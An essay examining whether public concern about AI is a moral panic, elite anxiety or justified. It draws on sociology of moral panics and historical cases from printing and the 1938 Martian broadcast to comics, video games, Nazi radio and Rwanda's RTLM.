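# Is public concern about AI a moral panic or a justified response to losing control of information?

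## What do "moral panic" and "elite panic" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, write articles and help decide what people see online, and many people worry about them. Some writers call this worry a moral panic, meaning widespread alarm about a supposed threat to a society's values that is out of proportion to the actual threat. They think it repeats earlier alarm about print, comics, radio and video games. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a paper from 2026, takes a cautious form of this view and suggests that some present concerns may fade, as worries about early portable cameras did. Other writers think the worriers are mostly elites who are losing their say over what the public reads and hears. Still others think the loss of control is real and the concern is justified.

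"Moral panic" and "elite panic" both come from sociology, where they had narrower meanings than they usually have in this dispute.

### The Mods and the Rockers

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave "moral panic" its academic meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). He studied a series of skirmishes between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers, in English seaside towns in the early 1960s. The fighting was real, but Cohen thought only the response to it was new, because other young people had long been having the same kind of brawls at seaside resorts and after football matches.

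Cohen started from labelling theory. On that theory no act is deviant in itself; it becomes deviant when people with enough authority call it so, and the label can then push the labelled group further into the behaviour. If that was right, the newspapers' picture of two warring factions should have helped to create them. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, a review of the field, reports that this effect proved difficult to demonstrate. What came out more clearly was a pattern in the reaction, which Critcher divides into six steps:

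1. A condition, an episode or a group emerges, and people come to see it as a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present it in a stereotyped form.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people take a moral stand against it.
4. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities find ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

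Cohen did not think the sequence was inevitable, since events can stop it at any point. In the last step, the problem may grow after the alarm about it, so a moral panic in Cohen's sense can be about a real problem.

The press mattered most in the early stages. Newspapers exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse if nobody acted, and made the words "Mod" and "Rocker" signs of menace. This didn't require a conspiracy, because ordinary news routines favour stories about public disorder. The coverage made the two groups into folk devils, Cohen's name for those whom a moral panic casts as the source of the threat. Also involved were moral entrepreneurs, who campaign to make others recognise a threat, and the police, courts and politicians, whom Cohen called the control culture. All of them acted in the name of the public, but the people Cohen interviewed both accepted the basic media images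 and doubted them. In response to the episode, legislators toughened a drugs measure that was already in progress and introduced another on criminal damage, though Cohen thought both served as much as rituals as practical remedies.

### Five criteria and three origins

Cohen described how a panic unfolds. In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda offered a way to recognise one, with five criteria:

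- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Polls, press coverage and lobbying are the usual evidence.
- Hostility: people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: society as a whole, or some definite part of it, broadly agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
- Disproportion: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant. Inflated or invented statistics are one sign of it, and a refusal to look at other things that do as much harm is another.
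- Volatility: the alarm erupts suddenly and dies down quickly, though the same issue can return.

Disproportion carries the most weight, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the whole concept rests on it.

The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, one of Critcher's examples, illustrates the criteria. A stranger abducted and murdered a boy, Adam Walsh, in Florida in 1981, and his parents became prominent activists. Campaigners falsely claimed that 1.5 million American children disappeared each year. The folk devil was the psychopathic stranger. Two federal laws followed, one in 1982 for a national records system and one in 1984 for a national centre. From 1985 the media attacked the inflated claims, and attention fell away.

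Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three accounts of where panics start. In the grassroots account, anxiety is already widespread among ordinary people, and the panic directs it at a specific target. In the elite-engineered account, a powerful group stirs up alarm over an issue it knows is exaggerated, to distract from problems it cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group account, panics start in the middle ranks of power, among professional associations, religious bodies, police forces and campaigns. Goode and Ben-Yehuda gave elites a marginal role and thought the most effective panics combine popular feeling with middle-class agitation. Others disagree. According to David, Rohloff and colleagues in *The Idea of Moral Panic*, Critcher would reserve the term for cases in which elites strengthen their authority by scapegoating outsiders.

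Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds two features from Cohen's original study that the five criteria leave out: moral soul-searching, and a conviction that the offending behaviour is a symptom of wider decay. Without them, almost any exaggerated fear would qualify as a moral panic. Garland separates moral panics from reactions to hazards such as global warming or a nuclear accident, where people fear more for their health and safety than for their moral code. He does not treat the distinction as strict, because a scare about a material hazard often ends in an argument about how people ought to live. Concern about AI includes both moral fears, such as students no longer writing their own essays, and safety fears, such as weapons.

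### When the threat is a new medium

Cohen's folk devils were young people. Kirsten Drotner, a Danish media scholar, coined "media panic" for a moral panic about a new medium. In her account, the existing media start and spread the discussion, which is emotional and treats the new medium as either good or bad. Children and young people are the supposed victims, and the loudest participants are religious, professional or political groups with a stake in the outcome. Drotner thought societies use these panics to argue over their cultural norms, and sometimes to change them, so she did not treat them as mere foolishness.

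"Technopanic" extends the idea from media to technology in general. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, uses the term for intense public and political reactions to a new technology. Taken literally, his definition covers such reactions whether or not they are excessive. Critics of AI alarm generally use the word to mean that the reaction is excessive, so showing that a reaction is intense is not enough to show that it is a technopanic in their sense.

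In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben tries to explain why such episodes keep coming back. She names the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill forever, only to see it roll down each time. The cycle has four stages.

It begins with the creation of a panic. A new technology spreads, takes up more of children's time, and coincides with some trend that already troubles adults, such as teenage violence or poor mental health. Many people are also technological determinists, meaning they think technology drives social change and society can do little to steer it. This makes it easy to blame the trend on the new technology. In one survey that Orben cites, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

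Politicians then take up the worry. Ministers win good headlines by standing up to technology companies on behalf of children, and the subject is more comfortable for them than inequality or cuts to health care. They leave researchers to find a solution, and the funding and prestige researchers gain from this work give them their own stake in the concern.

Orben calls the third stage "wheel reinvention". Researchers have no shared theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with each one. At first they treat the technology as a single thing and children as a single audience, and study whether the technology harms children. In later studies they separate ages, kinds of content and reasons for use, and the answers become more complicated. Psychologists have repeated this process with radio, comic books, television, video games and social media, and asked whether each was addictive.

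In the last stage, scientific findings come too late to guide policy. By then a newer technology has caught the public's attention, and the cycle restarts.

Orben's account is weaker support for dismissing a new alarm than it seems. She writes that evidence did not resolve the worry in any of her cases; people moved on to the next device. The fading of a fear is therefore weak evidence that it was mistaken. Orben also draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive, so waiting for proof is also risky. But she considers the opposite policy, under which a company must show that a product is harmless before anyone may use it, extreme and too dismissive of benefits.

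### Officials who fear the public

"Elite panic" has a separate origin in disaster research. Sociologists had studied behaviour in emergencies since the 1950s and found that ordinary people seldom panic. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites, the people in charge, can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. They drew examples from their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They described their argument as evocative rather than definitive, but later users of the phrase have tended to omit that caveat.

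The writer Rebecca Solnit popularised the idea in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009). In an interview excerpted in Schneier on Security's blog post *Elite Panic*, she credits Chess and Clarke with the term and says that elites tend to see people as selfish and almost monstrous. In another excerpt, published as *Elite Panic* by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, she describes a stereotype of the public as either wolves or sheep. A standard example is Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when officials acted on rumours of violence in New Orleans and moved emergency crews from search and rescue to stopping looting.

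An official who expects the public to panic has a reason to withhold bad news. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic. The Scholar's Stage's *Scrap the Myth of Panic* defines elite panic as a fearful distrust of the public that leads those in power to restrict information. Writers on free speech, including the Danish lawyer Jacob Mchangama, have since applied the phrase to alarm about what people will do with unfiltered speech.

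Disaster researchers could call the officials' fear a panic because they had decades of observations of how crowds behave. Those observations don't cover speech, so calling fear of unfiltered information a panic requires separate evidence that people cope well with such information. Elite panic also differs from Goode and Ben-Yehuda's elite-engineered panic, because elites in an elite panic believe in the threat, while those who engineer a panic know it is exaggerated.

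### Out of proportion to what?

The most persistent objection to these concepts concerns measurement. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that the alarm over "mugging" in Britain in the early 1970s was a moral panic, partly on the ground that the crime figures had not become dramatically worse. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995, first published in 1986), Waddington found two errors in their argument. One was that they had confused the rate of change with the amount of change. Suppose robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in one year and to 2,100 in the next. The growth rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but the second year adds 600 robberies and the first only 500. A reader who looks only at the rate will think that matters are improving. Waddington concluded that the evidence supported the opposite of Hall's reading.

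His other objection, which does not depend on the figures, is that Hall and colleagues gave no criterion for judging whether a reaction is proportionate. Without one, nobody can tell a moral panic from a sober appraisal of a bad situation.

Goode (2008), in *moral panics and disproportionality*, answered Waddington and later critics who had defended the American reaction to the drug LSD in the 1960s. He accused them of inconsistency, because if nobody can compare concern with harm, nobody can call the concern proportionate either. He himself compared LSD with alcohol, which did at least as much damage and caused far less outrage. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater danger than the Vietnam war. A study in *Science* in 1967 reported that the drug damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country, while a careful refutation in 1971 got much less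 attention. From cases like this Goode drew a list of signs that concern is disproportionate, including atrocity stories that turn out false, rare outcomes that people cite as typical, words such as "plague" and "epidemic", and proposals to suspend constitutional guarantees.

Goode is right that two harms can be compared, at least when both have a record. The clues are weaker evidence because they show that alarmed people are reasoning badly, and people can reason badly about a real danger. They help least with a harm that has not happened yet. Garland notes that researchers can measure conduct and damage, and sometimes risk, but that disputes about proportion are usually about a potential threat and a perceived moral danger.

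Garland's examples suggest that the analyst's sympathies also matter. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books exposing moral panics, set out to show that fears of child pornography on the internet were overblown, but he found a substantial problem and tried to raise the alarm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several specialists in moral panics declined to use the term for the reaction, though they conceded that it met most of the criteria. Some scholars used the term a few years later, when fear had subsided.

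Scholars also disagree about whether modern societies can still produce the consensus that the definition requires. In 1995 Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued that the old model no longer applied because the media had become too varied and folk devils too able to answer back. Garland accepts much of this and thinks that many disputes now look more like culture wars. *Social media and moral panics* argues instead that online platforms, on balance, make people more prone to panic.

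Cohen later became concerned with the opposite failing, denial, in which a society responds to a real harm with silence or excuses. Garland reports Cohen's three forms of denial: claiming that nothing happened, that what happened is not what people think, or that it was not really bad. Cohen (2011), in *Whose side were we on?*, argued that the concept of moral panic always involves a value judgement and that some moral panics are good, although scholars invariably study the bad ones. By good panics he meant alarm about state crimes, corporate crimes and damage to the environment. David and colleagues note that Critcher considers a "good moral panic" a contradiction in terms. Brisman and South (2015), in *New "Folk Devils," Denials and Climate Change*, used Cohen's ideas on both panic and denial to analyse organised campaigns that play down climate change.

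Sociologists have a term for too much alarm and one for too little but, as Garland points out, none for the right amount. Here, "justified concern" means concern in proportion to the evidence of harm or serious risk, regardless of who holds it or why.

### Who loses control, and to whom?

"Losing control of information flows" is as ambiguous as "panic". Information flows are the routes information takes from its sources to the public, including the people and systems that select, rank and rewrite it on the way. People who complain of losing control of them may mean any of three things.

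They may mean that gatekeepers are losing control to the public. Gatekeepers are the people and institutions that decide which information reaches a wide public, such as newspaper editors, broadcasters and censors. Gatekeepers lose influence if anyone can publish, or can ask a machine a question instead of going through an expert. Whether that is harmful depends largely on how well they did the job and how well the public manages without them.

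Or they may mean that the public is losing control to companies or states. A firm that runs a chatbot or a ranking system can decide what millions of people see, and a government can pressure the firm. Newspaper editors and their readers can both lose power to these new gatekeepers, who may be harder to see and remove than the old ones.

The remaining possibility is that people are losing control of information to the AI systems themselves. Software selects and writes the material, and nobody, including the company that built it, fully decides or can fully explain what it produces. This differs from catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes deaths on a vast scale or permanently escapes human control, and a person can fear either one without the other.

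If public concern about AI is a moral panic, it exceeds the harm and the risk, follows the course of earlier alarms, and should subside without the damage people feared. If it expresses elite anxiety, it should be strongest among those who used to control what the public reads and hears, and should centre on what ordinary people will do with information. If it is justified, it should be proportionate to the evidence, and people with no position of influence to defend should share it.

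The elite explanation addresses who worries and why, not how large the threat is. Elite anxiety can therefore exist alongside either moral panic or justified concern. For example, an editor may fear for the newspaper's authority and still be right that readers are worse informed. A single fear cannot be both a moral panic and a justified concern, but the public may overrate one danger of AI and judge another correctly.

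## What happened in earlier alarms about media and technology?

People who call concern about AI a moral panic usually point to earlier alarms that now look foolish. Some of those alarms came from gatekeepers who stood to lose their position, though not all did. Some described a change that never happened, while others identified a real change but misjudged whether it was bad. However, radio did serious harm in Germany in the 1930s and in Rwanda in 1994, and economists have tried to measure it.

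### Printing

Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, sent a polemic against printing to Doge Nicolò Marcello, Venice's chief magistrate. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* dates it by Marcello's short term, which ran from August 1473 to December 1474. Printing had reached Venice only a few years before. Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing* quotes Filippo's line that the pen is a virgin and the printing press a whore. He complained that printers sold cheap books that would inflame the young while true writers went hungry. He also thought that handwritten texts taught better, and he feared mistakes in printed ones, especially in sacred works. Humanist scholars worried about mistakes too, so that complaint did not come only from people who copied books for a living.

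Venice kept its printers. It had already given a five-year monopoly to one of them, a German immigrant called Johannes of Speyer. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, describes this as the first known printing privilege from a European government. The city had granted similar monopolies since the fourteenth century to immigrants who brought new skills. By 1500 it was one of the largest printing centres in Europe.

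Authorities tried to control what printers produced. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI ordered printers in four German church provinces to get their archbishop's permission before printing anything. In his decree, he praised printing as a way to spread approved books but condemned its use to spread harmful ones. Venice had its own censors by 1545, when a decree regulated how they revised books and the relations between authors and printers. Primary Sources on Copyright places that decree in a series of measures to keep the printing trade in order, though many people celebrate it as Europe's first copyright law.

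Filippo had a stake in the matter, since printing threatened the income and standing of scribes. He was largely right about the change. Books became cheap and printers replaced scribes, although History of Information suggests that the early effect was milder than he implied. But he was wrong to think cheap books were bad. The Church had more to lose than he did and judged the threat to itself more accurately. Martin Luther began his protest 16 years after Alexander's decree, and printers spread his pamphlets across Germany faster than bishops could suppress them. The Church lost control of what people read about religion, and whether that was a harm depends on one's view of the Reformation.

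### The Martian invasion of 1938

The best-known panic of the radio age probably never happened on a large scale. On 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, the H. G. Wells novel about an invasion from Mars. Much of the play was written as news bulletins interrupting a music programme. The next day the *New York Times* reported "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact", and other papers wrote of a terrorised nation. The federal regulator opened an inquiry and a senator promised a bill to control broadcasts, but neither led to a penalty or a law.

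Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton University, gave the story academic standing with *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), which estimated that at least a million people had been frightened. The BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic* reports his fuller figures as six million listeners, of whom perhaps 1.2 million felt "frightened" or "disturbed". By his count, about four in five listeners felt neither, and those who felt disturbed did not necessarily panic.

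Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, traced the origins of Cantril's book through the archives of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had given $67,000 for two years of radio research at Princeton. Paul Lazarsfeld directed the research and was by then on bad terms with Cantril. He and a colleague, Herta Herzog, did much of the early work on the broadcast, but Cantril took the credit, apparently in a settlement that let Lazarsfeld keep the research institute. The team called the work the "Mass Hysteria Study", a name that presupposed hysteria, and hurried it into print while the project's funding was up for renewal. Pooley and Socolow found that the book nonetheless treated radio's influence as complicated, although textbooks cite it as an example of the "magic bullet" theory, which holds that media put beliefs straight into people's heads.

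In the same year the two scholars argued in *Slate* that the panic was "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable", as quoted in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated ‘War of the Worlds’ panic*. Their best evidence is the size of the audience. Socolow told WNYC Studios that 98 per cent of people surveyed during the broadcast were listening to something else or not listening at all. A survey that CBS commissioned the next morning also found few listeners. Cantril's estimate of six million was higher, but even that was nearly 5 per cent of the population, so most Americans missed the play. His researchers also looked into claims that hospitals had treated people for shock and found them false, Freethink reports. In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, Pooley and Socolow (2018) drew on work by the historian A. Brad Schwartz and others to conclude that fewer than 50 people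 were frightened enough to flee outside. Some of those may have been reacting to telephone calls from worried relatives.

Radio was taking newspapers' advertising, and the two scholars think the papers reported a panic to show that radio was an untrustworthy source of news. PBS's *The Legend of the War of the Worlds* also summarises this argument. Skeptic Ink's *Terror from the Skies* (2013) questions it, because the conflict between newspapers and radio was mostly over by 1938 and editors could have printed the story because it was a great one. The evidence about motive is thinner than the evidence about the audience. Editors certainly controlled what their papers printed and competed with radio, but their reports of a panic were wrong whatever their motive.

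### Comics

Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, led the campaign against comic books after the Second World War. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) he argued from his own cases that comics led children into delinquency. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* reports that he also saw a perverse meaning in Wonder Woman's golden lasso and a homosexual one in Batman and Robin's partnership. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, a wave of newspaper and magazine articles followed the book, and journalists seemed to find crimes inspired by comics everywhere.

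A US Senate subcommittee held televised hearings on comics and delinquency in 1954. Hoping to avoid a law, publishers adopted the Comics Code, a set of self-censorship rules, and much of the industry collapsed. The pressure also reached experts at the Child Study Association of America, which had seen benefits in comics and thought children had a legitimate need for exciting stories. According to the University of Minnesota Libraries' description of its files, the association tried to defend that position as the controversy grew, then took a harder line on "bad comics".

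Carol Tilley, a professor of library science at the University of Illinois, told Boing Boing (2013) that she had gone to Wertham's papers to look for letters from librarians. On the first day, she noticed that his sources did not match his book. Some of his evidence was unaltered. In much of the rest, he had changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other causes of their troubles, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.'d comic book industry*. Tilley's 2012 article says that he also fabricated some evidence.

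Tilley's discovery removes the main support for Wertham's claim, though it does not test whether comics affected children. No later research has established that comics caused delinquency. Wertham was right that children were reading comics in huge numbers, but apparently wrong about their effects. His motives are harder to explain as those of a threatened elite. Parents, teachers and librarians had some control over children's reading, which children could get around by buying comics with pocket money, but Wertham had no such position to protect. He had also testified in a Delaware case, which Black families won in 1952, about the damage that segregated schools did to their children. He seems to have been a sincere moral entrepreneur who adjusted his data to fit a conclusion he already believed.

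### Video games

In December 1993, US senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl opened hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. The industry responded by creating an age-rating board in 1994. The alarm returned in 1999, when two students who had played the shooting game *Doom* murdered 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. California banned the sale of violent games to minors in 2005, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011.

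The evidence before the Court fell far short of supporting the prediction. In a typical experiment, volunteers play a violent or a peaceful game, and the researcher then measures a small act of aggression, such as how loud a blast of noise each volunteer chooses for an opponent. The majority of the justices accepted that such studies found small differences in the minutes after play. But the state's expert conceded that the effects were about the same as those of television violence, and that researchers had also found them after Bugs Bunny cartoons. In 2020 the American Psychological Association said that violent games had a small, reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there was not enough evidence that they caused violent behaviour.

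Arrests of young Americans for violent crime peaked in 1994 and had fallen by more than half by the mid-2010s, while games became more realistic and more popular. Crime has many causes, so games may still have had a small effect. The campaigners were right that violent play was spreading, but the wave of youth violence they expected did not follow. Games did not displace senators or psychologists as gatekeepers, although politicians could gain from the issue, as Orben's account of technology panics would predict.

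### Online predators and social media

Fear of adults using the internet to find children peaked in the United States in the mid-2000s. The television programme *To Catch a Predator* filmed men who arrived at a house expecting to meet a child. In 2006 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 15 for a bill requiring many schools and libraries to block social networks, but the Senate never passed it. In 2008, 49 state attorneys general and the social network MySpace agreed to set up a task force, which Harvard's Berkman Center ran.

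The task force found that young people's most frequent problem online was bullying, mostly by others of their own age. When adults committed sexual crimes against minors they had met online, the victims were usually adolescents who knew that they were meeting an adult for sex, rather than the small children deceived by strangers that most people imagined. Several attorneys general objected that the research was out of date, and the dangers have since changed. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American investigators received reports of at least 12,600 young victims, mostly boys, whom criminals had tricked into sending sexual images and then blackmailed for money. At least 20 of the victims killed themselves. Although the campaigners of 2006 were wrong about the typical case, the internet had given criminals a new way to reach children, as they warned.

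People now disagree about whether social media harms young people's mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for a rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody could yet call social media safe enough for children. From December 2025 Australia required the largest platforms to keep out users under 16.

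Most of the early evidence was correlational, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin addressed this problem by studying how Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. They found that students' mental health became somewhat worse after Facebook reached their college. This is good evidence of harm, but it comes from an early version of one platform and from students older than the children at the centre of the debate. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

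News organisations have lost advertising to the platforms and so have a financial interest in the alarm, but most of the people who are worried are not gatekeepers, and they include the young. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 48 per cent of American teenagers said that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, while only 14 per cent said the same of themselves. Psychologists call this kind of gap the third-person effect, the tendency to think that other people are more easily swayed by media than oneself. The survey cannot show whether the teenagers overrate the harm to others or underrate the harm to themselves. People agree that social media has changed how the young spend their time, but disagree about how much harm this does and to whom.

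### Radio and the rise of the Nazis

Germany is an unusually clear case because radio worked first against the Nazis and then for them. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared parts of the country with better and worse access to radio. They relied partly on predicted signal strength, because people who bought radios differed from people who did not, and comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been misleading. They used local radio subscription figures to check at what strength a better signal meant more listeners.

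Under the democratic Weimar government, which broadcast its own political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the last competitive election followed on 5 March. In those five weeks, radio stations broadcast in support of the Nazis, and the effect reversed. Once the Nazis had full control, radio propaganda led more ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write anti-Semitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a Nazi newspaper. This effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, while the broadcasts had the opposite effect where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

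Nazi radio helped the regime most where listeners already half agreed with it, so it was not a "magic bullet" that worked everywhere. The Weimar government had controlled who could broadcast and stood to lose power, and any fear it had of letting the Nazis on air was justified. Its control of the airwaves helped it for a while, then passed to Hitler along with the rest of the state.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

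In Rwanda the harm was quicker and worse. Hardliners from the Hutu majority founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on the air in July 1993 and soon became the country's most popular station, with music, gossip and phone-in shows. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, because few people in the countryside could read a newspaper. After attackers shot down the president's aircraft on 6 April 1994, killing him, extremists seized the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Between 500,000 and a million people died in about a hundred days. RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, urged Hutus to kill them, and made clear that nobody would punish the killers.

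Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing in Rwanda the radio station RTLM caused. He took the number of participants from local courts, which had prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly in militias, and about 432,000 for individual violence. He used transmitter-planning software and a map divided into 90-metre squares to predict what share of each village could receive RTLM. His matched records covered 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages.

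The obvious difficulty is that RTLM's founders may have put their transmitters where people were already hostile to Tutsis. Yanagizawa-Drott dealt with this in steps. He adjusted for each village's distance from the transmitter, and then for its altitude and hilliness, since high villages get a better signal and may differ in other ways. Finally he compared villages only with others in the same commune, the next administrative unit up. What remained was largely a matter of luck, namely whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. In simplified form, his equation was:

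log(participants) = β × (share of village with reception) + village characteristics + commune effect + error

The number β measures how participation changes with reception. On average, villages had reception over about 19 per cent of their area, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in reception was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participants. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so the cause was apparently RTLM's content rather than radio reception itself.

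Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours could hear the station. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 16,000 militia members to this indirect effect and 6,000 to direct reception, together more than a quarter of those prosecuted for militia violence. This fits interviews in which killers described local leaders who heard the broadcasts and then recruited face to face in the next village. In total, he attributed about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10 per cent of all perpetrators. The share of deaths may have been larger, because militias probably did most of the killing.

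Danning, who worked for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group, disputed the estimate in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). His main objection is that data on reception do not show who listened. The 1991 census found radios in 34 per cent of households, but in Yanagizawa-Drott's data only about 20 per cent of the population had reception. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in other people's houses, and many probably took radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio at his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Danning also fitted the model to some of the villages and used it to predict participation in the others, and found that it predicted just as well without the reception data.

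These doubts are fair, but they do not undermine much of the estimate. If reception is a poor measure of listening and the errors are random, they will usually make a real effect look smaller than it was. The errors would have to follow the pattern of the violence to explain the result, and Danning has only indirect evidence that they did. A cause that accounts for a tenth of participation also should not be expected to improve predictions much when the model already includes the commune and the terrain. Danning cites Nyseth Brehm, who found no link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes, but her comparison leaves out the differences between neighbouring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on.

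Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, tested a stronger claim, common in films and popular books, that the station set off the genocide and drove most of the killers. He compared four possible broadcast ranges for RTLM with when killing began in about two-thirds of the communes, and none clearly supported the claim. The test is rough because Straus did not know the true range. A technician had testified that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in Kigali, the capital, but according to the official data that Yanagizawa-Drott later used, it was ten times as powerful. Straus also noted that the international tribunal for Rwanda listed only about ten cases in which RTLM named a person or place and an attack followed, and most of the 210 convicted perpetrators he interviewed said that local people had mobilised them. He concluded that the station's effect was "marginal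 but real". This is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10 per cent than it sounds, since on both accounts most of the killers would have taken part without RTLM.

Several people raised the alarm while there was still time to act. In February 1994 the two leaders of the United Nations mission in Rwanda, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh and Roméo Dallaire, recommended that it set up its own radio station, among other measures. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, their superiors responded passively to their requests for a more assertive approach. Once the killing had begun, human rights groups and members of Congress asked the American government to jam RTLM. In a reply dated 5 May, published in Ferroggiaro's *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (2001), the senior Pentagon official Frank Wisner called jamming "ineffective and expensive" and preferred to help the relief effort. The US Department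 of Defense's *DoD Support for Humanitarian Efforts in Rwanda* adds that jamming would have to continue day and night, would be dangerous, and might break international agreements on broadcasting. A senator asked again on 1 June, in the US Senate's *Letter to The Honorable Warren Christopher, Secretary of State* (1994). RTLM stayed on the air until rebels took power in mid-July.

If the 10 per cent estimate is right, jamming RTLM could not have stopped the genocide, but it might have kept tens of thousands of people from joining in. The people who asked for jamming had no control over Rwandan opinion to defend, and they were right about both the change and the harm. Rwanda's media gatekeepers were on RTLM's side. Ferdinand Nahimana, who helped to found the station and gave its journalists scripts to read, had earlier run the agency that regulated the country's media.

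## Do past false alarms show that the alarm about AI is false?

People who doubt that AI is dangerous often reason from history, in three steps:

1. People feared earlier technologies.
2. Those fears proved wrong.
3. The fear of AI is therefore probably wrong as well.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, applies this reasoning to claims that AI threatens human existence. It cites failed predictions, including a 1964 magazine article that announced an age of famine and warnings in the early 1970s that the earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. Other sceptics rely on Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old press clippings about feared inventions. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote that it made the pattern "vividly clear". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher,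 wondered whether it would one day include today's statements about human extinction. Pessimists Archive prints both remarks among its endorsements.

The second step is not true of every technology, since the people who feared Rwanda's radio station RTLM were right. So the argument can show at most that the alarm about AI is probably mistaken, and how probable that is depends on how often past alarms were right.

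### A reaction to anything new

The argument is stronger as a claim about people. If people fear almost anything new, they would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, and their fear would be very weak evidence of danger. There is some support for this. Pessimists Archive mentions a study that found people are more negative about technologies invented after they were born, and in Orben's cycle each new device revives the same worry.

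*Technophobia*, a critique of the concept, notes that the idea is periodically revived and that some writers trace the supposed phobia to ancient myths such as Prometheus. The critique calls the concept misleading because it treats people's reactions to new technology as symptoms of an illness. A weaver who expected a machine to take his job may have understood the machine's effects, even if he was also afraid of novelty.

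If people do become alarmed about new technologies whether or not they are dangerous, then public alarm is poor evidence of danger, but it doesn't follow that AI is safe. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast is a bad guide to whether the house is on fire, so someone has to go and look. To conclude that the alarm about AI is probably false, a sceptic also has to show that new technologies seldom do serious harm, which requires a fair count of cases.

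### Who chose the cases?

Pessimists Archive can't show how often fears of new technology come true, even if its clippings are genuine. Jason Feifer, who worked on it with its creator Louis Anslow, wrote in the *Washington Post* that "the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong", though he allowed that current fears might turn out to be justified. Feifer (2018) based this on years of reading about dozens of innovations that people now take for granted. But people take an innovation for granted because it turned out well enough, which excludes cases like leaded petrol. Public health scientists warned about it in 1925, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. The archive also selects its material for a purpose. Its stated aim is to cure fear of the new by recalling fear of the old, and its supporters fund it to defend technological progress.

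A single past false alarm is very weak evidence that the alarm about AI is false. People often argue that AI will turn out to be harmless because coffee did, after people had worried about it too. But everyone already knew that at least one fear in history had been mistaken, so another example should hardly change anyone's mind, especially when the speaker went looking for it. Somebody could answer with tobacco, which turned out to be as harmful as people had warned. To make the examples count, a sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected warnings.

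People worried about AI make the same mistake in reverse. They often recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterward. This example shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but it doesn't make any particular invention likely.

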